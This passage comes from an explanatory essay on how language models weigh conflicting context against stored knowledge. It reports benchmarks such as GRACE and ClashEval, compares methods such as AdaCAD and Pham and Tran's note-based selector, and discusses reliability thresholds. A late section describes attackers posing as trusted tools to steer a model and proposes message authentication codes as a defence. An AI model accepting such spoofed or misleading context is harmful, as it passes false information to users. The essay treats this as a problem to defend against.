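Pham and Tran argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) that better tuning can't solve this problem. They tested their argument on GRACE, a set of questions with facts from the public database Wikidata. One question asks which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital. Each question comes in four versions. In one, the supplied facts are right. In the others, a fact needed for the answer is missing, replaced by a false one (such as "Western Australia"), or given alongside the false one. The model's own knowledge is the same in all four, so only the context can explain a change in its answer.

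A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. The reported score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Suppose a method always handles right contexts in one way and wrong contexts in another. If π is the share of contexts that are right, its average score is

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

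A method's average score is a linear function of π, the share of contexts that are right. With Qwen3.5-35B, a plain prompt that supplied the facts scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. If half the contexts are right, the plain prompt averages 3 and Astute RAG averages 16. If 90 percent are right, the plain prompt averages 57 and Astute RAG averages 35. The two methods score the same when about 65 percent are right.

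Someone who knew π could use Astute RAG below that point and the plain prompt above it. If every possible method were available, the best score at each π would form a curve along the top of all the methods' lines. This curve bends upwards, so a method that is best at one value of π can be beaten at others. CAD and AdaCAD are both fixed with respect to π. AdaCAD changes α from token to token, but it follows the same rule whether 10 or 90 percent of the documents are right.

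The proof assumes that two collections of documents differ only in how many are correct. In practice, the collections may also contain different kinds of mistakes, which would change a method's score on wrong contexts and so move its line.

### Why disagreement doesn't show who is right

AdaCAD would avoid this problem if the divergence showed which source to believe. Pham and Tran start from Bayes' rule. When the document and the model's memory give different answers,

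log-odds that the document is right rather than the memory = prior log-odds + evidence log-odds

The prior log-odds here come from how often each source is right when they disagree. The evidence has to be more common when the document is right than when the memory is right, or the reverse. The divergence doesn't meet this condition because it is symmetric and measures only the size of the disagreement. For example, if a model gives Paris 90 percent from memory and 10 percent after reading a document, the divergence is the same as if those two percentages were swapped.

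Although the divergence is symmetric, it could still be informative if larger disagreements were more common when one source is wrong. Pham and Tran tested this possibility. On GRACE questions with a false fact, AdaCAD's α at the first token of the answer averaged 0.375 when Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without the context and 0.367 when it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the same question, α was 0.069 higher with a false fact than with true ones, so a large divergence is weak evidence that the context is wrong. But AdaCAD responds to a large divergence by following the context more.

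The consequences are clearest on the 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly by itself and for which the supplied fact was false.

| Method | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Pham and Tran's method | 16.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

With the plain prompt, Llama usually declined to answer. CAD and AdaCAD turned many of those refusals into wrong answers and recovered almost none of the knowledge stored in Llama. But when the supplied facts for these questions were true, AdaCAD answered 92.8 percent correctly, compared with 81.1 percent for the plain prompt. So AdaCAD is a good method only if the database is reliable.

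AdaCAD also scored worse on wrong contexts when α was larger. It scored −38 on the third with the lowest α and −79 on the third with the highest. This trend is weaker evidence than the table because it disappeared when Pham and Tran averaged α over the whole answer instead of using the first token.

### Asking the model what it knows

Pham and Tran's own method collects separate evidence about the model's memory. Before requesting an answer, it gives the model the question and the supplied facts and prompts it to write short notes from memory. A note can confirm a fact, contradict it, add another fact or connect two facts. The method repeats this step six times and counts how often each note appears, because learned facts tend to appear every time and guesses only sometimes.

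A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true. The software adds matching wording to each note, such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly". Next, the model reads the question, the facts and the notes, and writes an answer that separates the sources, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."

If the user needs a single answer, another trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. Pham and Tran trained it on data in which 25 percent of the contexts were right. For a different collection, the user states the expected share π, and the software adjusts the log-odds of any answer taken from the context:

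new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of π − log-odds of 25%

If π is 90 percent, this multiplies the odds by 27, so an answer that started at 40 percent rises to 95 percent. If π is 10 percent, the same answer falls to 18 percent. The software gives the most likely answer if that answer's probability is above 50 percent. Otherwise it declines, because answering at less than 50 percent loses points on average.

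Here, π is the reliability of a source, which the user states in advance. It changes how much the context affects the answer, but it doesn't multiply every piece of evidence by the same factor.

On GRACE as a whole, the method scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best of the other methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. When Pham and Tran varied the share of right contexts and set π to match, their method beat the best of the others by up to 26 points with Qwen. The lead shrank to almost nothing when nearly all contexts were right, because following the context works well there. Setting π to the true share gave their method an advantage, but they also gave the other methods one by picking the best of them for each share after seeing the scores.

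Most of the gain came from the notes. Removing them lowered the scores by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, more than removing any other component Pham and Tran tested. When the context was false, Qwen with the plain prompt correctly answered only 8.2 percent of the questions it could answer without any context. With notes, this rose to 67 percent. But each question took 5.2 seconds with Qwen instead of 0.07.

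### Where the method fails

The notes can't help if the model doesn't know the subject. Pham and Tran tested Qwen on housing law questions, which it got wrong 60 percent of the time on its own. Their method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. Raising π to 99 percent raised their method's score to 8.8, as expected, because a model that knows little should follow the statute.

Outdated knowledge also causes errors. With Qwen, the method lost 16.1 points on GRACE questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, when the supplied facts were right. A note can be out of date even when the model is confident in it, and repeated runs will then agree on the old answer.

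The selector's estimates also didn't generalize well to new material. On ClashEval, the set of altered web pages that Wu and colleagues built, it gave Llama's answers an average 49 percent probability of being right, but only 18 percent were. Pham and Tran's method scored −29.1, better than CAD and AdaCAD but worse than GenRead, which ignores the page and scored −9.5. GenRead had an advantage because 89 percent of the pages in this test contained errors and it declined to answer 62 percent of the questions. On the unaltered pages, GenRead scored 53.9 points lower than Pham and Tran's method.

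An earlier version of the selector failed because it was trained on questions where the last item in a note was often the answer. Given a question about an author who had piloted steamboats, it chose "Mississippi River".

Someone also has to supply π. A company could estimate it by checking a sample of its documents by hand, but a single figure for a whole search engine would treat a medical reference and a forum joke alike. Google would have needed a separate estimate for forum posts, or for jokes, to catch the glue advice.

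### Comparing two confidences

Wu and colleagues tried a correction on ClashEval that takes much less compute. They had the model answer with the page and without it, and kept the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 69.3 percent.

However, the two averages are not on the same scale. Answers given with a page nearly always had high probabilities, while the probabilities of answers from memory were spread fairly evenly. An average of 85 percent might therefore be high for an answer from memory but low for an answer from a page. When Wu and colleagues ranked each answer against others of its own kind and compared the ranks, accuracy rose to 75.4 percent. Switching to the model's answer from memory at random, often enough to keep the same number of wrong answers from memory, gave only 57.5 percent, so the ranks do help identify the right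 answer.

The correction reduced one kind of error but increased another. GPT-4o wrongly followed the page in 30.4 percent of all cases before the correction and 10.7 percent after it. It wrongly kept its own answer in 2.1 percent of cases before and 8.5 percent after. These figures give equal weight to cases where only the page was right and cases where only the model's memory was right. If the page is right in more than about 75 percent of such cases, the correction causes more of these errors than it prevents. This is Pham and Tran's point about straight lines again, and it means the correction could make an ordinary search engine worse.

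Pham and Tran tested the correction on ClashEval with Llama. The correction scored −55.9 and the plain prompt scored −40.2. The prompts also differed, so the correction may not account for the whole gap.

### Why ordinary calibration isn't enough

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibrating its answers from memory would correct the prior, but the model could still misjudge the source. Suppose it is 80 percent sure of an answer and is right in 80 percent of such cases. A document then supports the only other possible answer. The model treats the document as 90 percent reliable, but its author chose between the two answers by tossing a coin. The model's confidence in its original answer drops to 31 percent, although that answer is still right 80 percent of the time.

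Calibrating the model on questions with documents helps, but it can hide the same mistake. Suppose the model knows nothing about a set of questions, each with two possible answers. Half the documents come from a source that is right 95 percent of the time, and half from a source that is right 60 percent of the time. If the model is 77.5 percent sure of every document's answer, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but it trusts the first source too little and the second too much. A developer would find this only by checking calibration separately for each source.

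The average can also fail when the documents change. With Llama, the selector's probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on GRACE. On ClashEval they were off by 31 points, even after Pham and Tran supplied the true share of correct pages.

### Training a better balance

Developers could also train a model to resolve conflicts between documents and its memory. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that gives the model three signals: whether the document is about the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. The third signal is evidence about the model's memory alone, which a symmetric divergence can't provide. Misleading documents overrode the model 29.3 percentage points less often with this method than with prompting.

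It did poorly on GRACE, scoring 17.0 with Llama, compared with 27.5 for the plain prompt. Pham and Tran had to retrain it because Ye and colleagues had released neither the trained version nor its data, so some of the shortfall may come from the reconstruction. It may also have learned a balance that suited its training documents but not those in GRACE.

The balance also depends on what the training rewards. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied two copies of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommends one and is then told which one the user preferred. The user's tastes stay the same, so the model can infer them from earlier choices.

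One copy of the model learned to predict the user's actual choices. The other learned to imitate an ideal observer, whose recommendations are sometimes wrong because it has seen only a few choices. The copy that imitated the ideal observer later agreed with it 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the copy trained on the user's actual choices. The original model's agreement was close to the 33 percent expected by chance.

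Right answers are worse training targets than an ideal observer's recommendations, probably because the evidence doesn't always support the right answer. If a user has chosen one cheap, direct flight, nobody can tell whether price or the lack of stops mattered more. Training on the user's next choice rewards a lucky guess about this, while the ideal observer's recommendation reflects what the evidence supports.

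Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for each copy's beliefs about the user in its internal activity. The copy that had imitated the ideal observer had beliefs closer to the observer's. Transferring those beliefs into the other copy improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as the first copy's. Training had therefore affected both what the models believed and how they used those beliefs.

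Nothing in the flight task conflicts with the model's stored facts, and the user's choices are reliable evidence except in a few deliberately noisy tests. To apply the method to knowledge conflicts, developers would need training examples in which documents of varying reliability contradict the model's stored facts. They would then train the model to give the ideal observer's answer, even when a usually reliable document is wrong. Rewarding only true answers might teach the model to reject that document without evidence that it was wrong.

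### Trust that depends on the question

Knowing exactly how reliable a source is isn't enough to decide whether a model should consult it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gives a threshold for how often the source must be right for consulting it to raise accuracy. The threshold depends on how accurate the model is without the source, after a correct proposal from it, and after a wrong one. If these figures were 10, 90 and 15 percent on a hard set of problems, the threshold would be below zero, so any source would help. If they were 95, 97 and 40 percent on an easy set, the source would have to be right more than 96 percent of the time. A source that is right 80 percent of the time would raise accuracy on the hard set from 10 to 75 percent and lower it on the easy set from 95 to about 86 percent.

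This is why no rule based only on the source, such as "always use the calculator", was best for any of the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested. For eight of them, the threshold was negative on problems that the model solved about 10 percent of the time, so even a source that was always narrowly wrong was useful on those problems.

A system could estimate how hard a question is by asking the model several times without the source. Kawada and Kellis used 48 attempts and could check them against the right answers. A working system usually doesn't have those answers, so it would have to rely on whether the attempts agree, which is risky because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

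The threshold is useful mainly because models combine evidence badly. An ideal observer wouldn't need it, since extra information never lowers its average accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 21 percentage points of accuracy compared with an ideal observer with the same prior, and Gemma-4-31B lost up to 26. Deciding when to show a model a source avoids some of that loss without correcting how the model weighs evidence.

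### Checking who sent a message

Reliability estimates help little if anyone can pose as a reliable source. An attacker who imitates a calculator's output gains as much influence over the model as the calculator has, and training on the text won't let the model distinguish an exact copy from real output.

Kawada and Kellis conclude that software outside the conversation has to verify the source. One way is to use a *message authentication code*, a short tag that the tool computes from its output and a secret key. The receiving software recomputes the tag and rejects the output if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can write "this result is verified", but can't produce a valid tag.

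This could also help a model that is too suspicious. In the earlier example of a model that suspects a test, a hundred articles dated 2025 leave it only 50 percent sure of the year, because a trickster could have forged them all. If the software confirmed that one article came from a newspaper and was correctly dated, forgery would no longer explain that article, and the model should become almost certain of the year.

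Verification establishes who sent a message, not whether it is true. Even if Reddit had signed the glue post, the software would still need an estimate of how reliable Reddit is on cooking, and that estimate would have to affect the decision. As the logic puzzles showed, a model can reject an answer and then use it anyway, so the software should enforce the results of important checks itself instead of relying on the model.

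### What comes from psychiatry?

Most of these remedies need only Bayes' rule and a way to count mistakes, so someone could develop them without knowing any theory of delusion. Pham and Tran's π is an ordinary prior on whether a source is right, Bayesian fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an ideal observer, and the reliability threshold compares average accuracies. Verification matters because an ideal observer needs to know where its evidence came from.

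CAD's α is the closest match to precision in the psychiatric sense, because it multiplies the effect of the evidence. Its record shows the risk of correcting an imbalance with a single multiplier. If the same multiplier applies to good and bad sources, correcting a model that trusts its context too little will make it trust false documents too much.

The more useful suggestion from the psychiatric models is to weaken the prior as it gets older. In the learning models of Piray and Daw, volatility reduces the precision of old beliefs. Suppose a language model assigned 95 percent probability to its answer about who held an office at its knowledge cutoff, and such offices change hands with a probability of 2 percent a month. After 18 months, its confidence in that answer should be about 66 percent before it reads anything. If a source that is right 90 percent of the time then names the only plausible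 successor, confidence in the old answer should fall to 18 percent. Without the adjustment for age, it would fall only to 68 percent, and the model would keep the old answer. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the prior includes the rate of change, but none of the methods above includes it. Such an adjustment might have reduced the losses on questions about organisations.

Circular inference suggests checking whether a system counts the same evidence more than once. Several websites may have copied the same report, and a model may reread its own earlier answer as part of the conversation. Software could group the copies and hide the earlier answer. But in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, hiding Gemma's answer made the model give way to opposing advice far more often, even when the advice didn't justify a change. With its answer hidden, the model was less stubborn but trusted the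 adviser too much, so a developer would have to correct the stubbornness and the excessive trust together.
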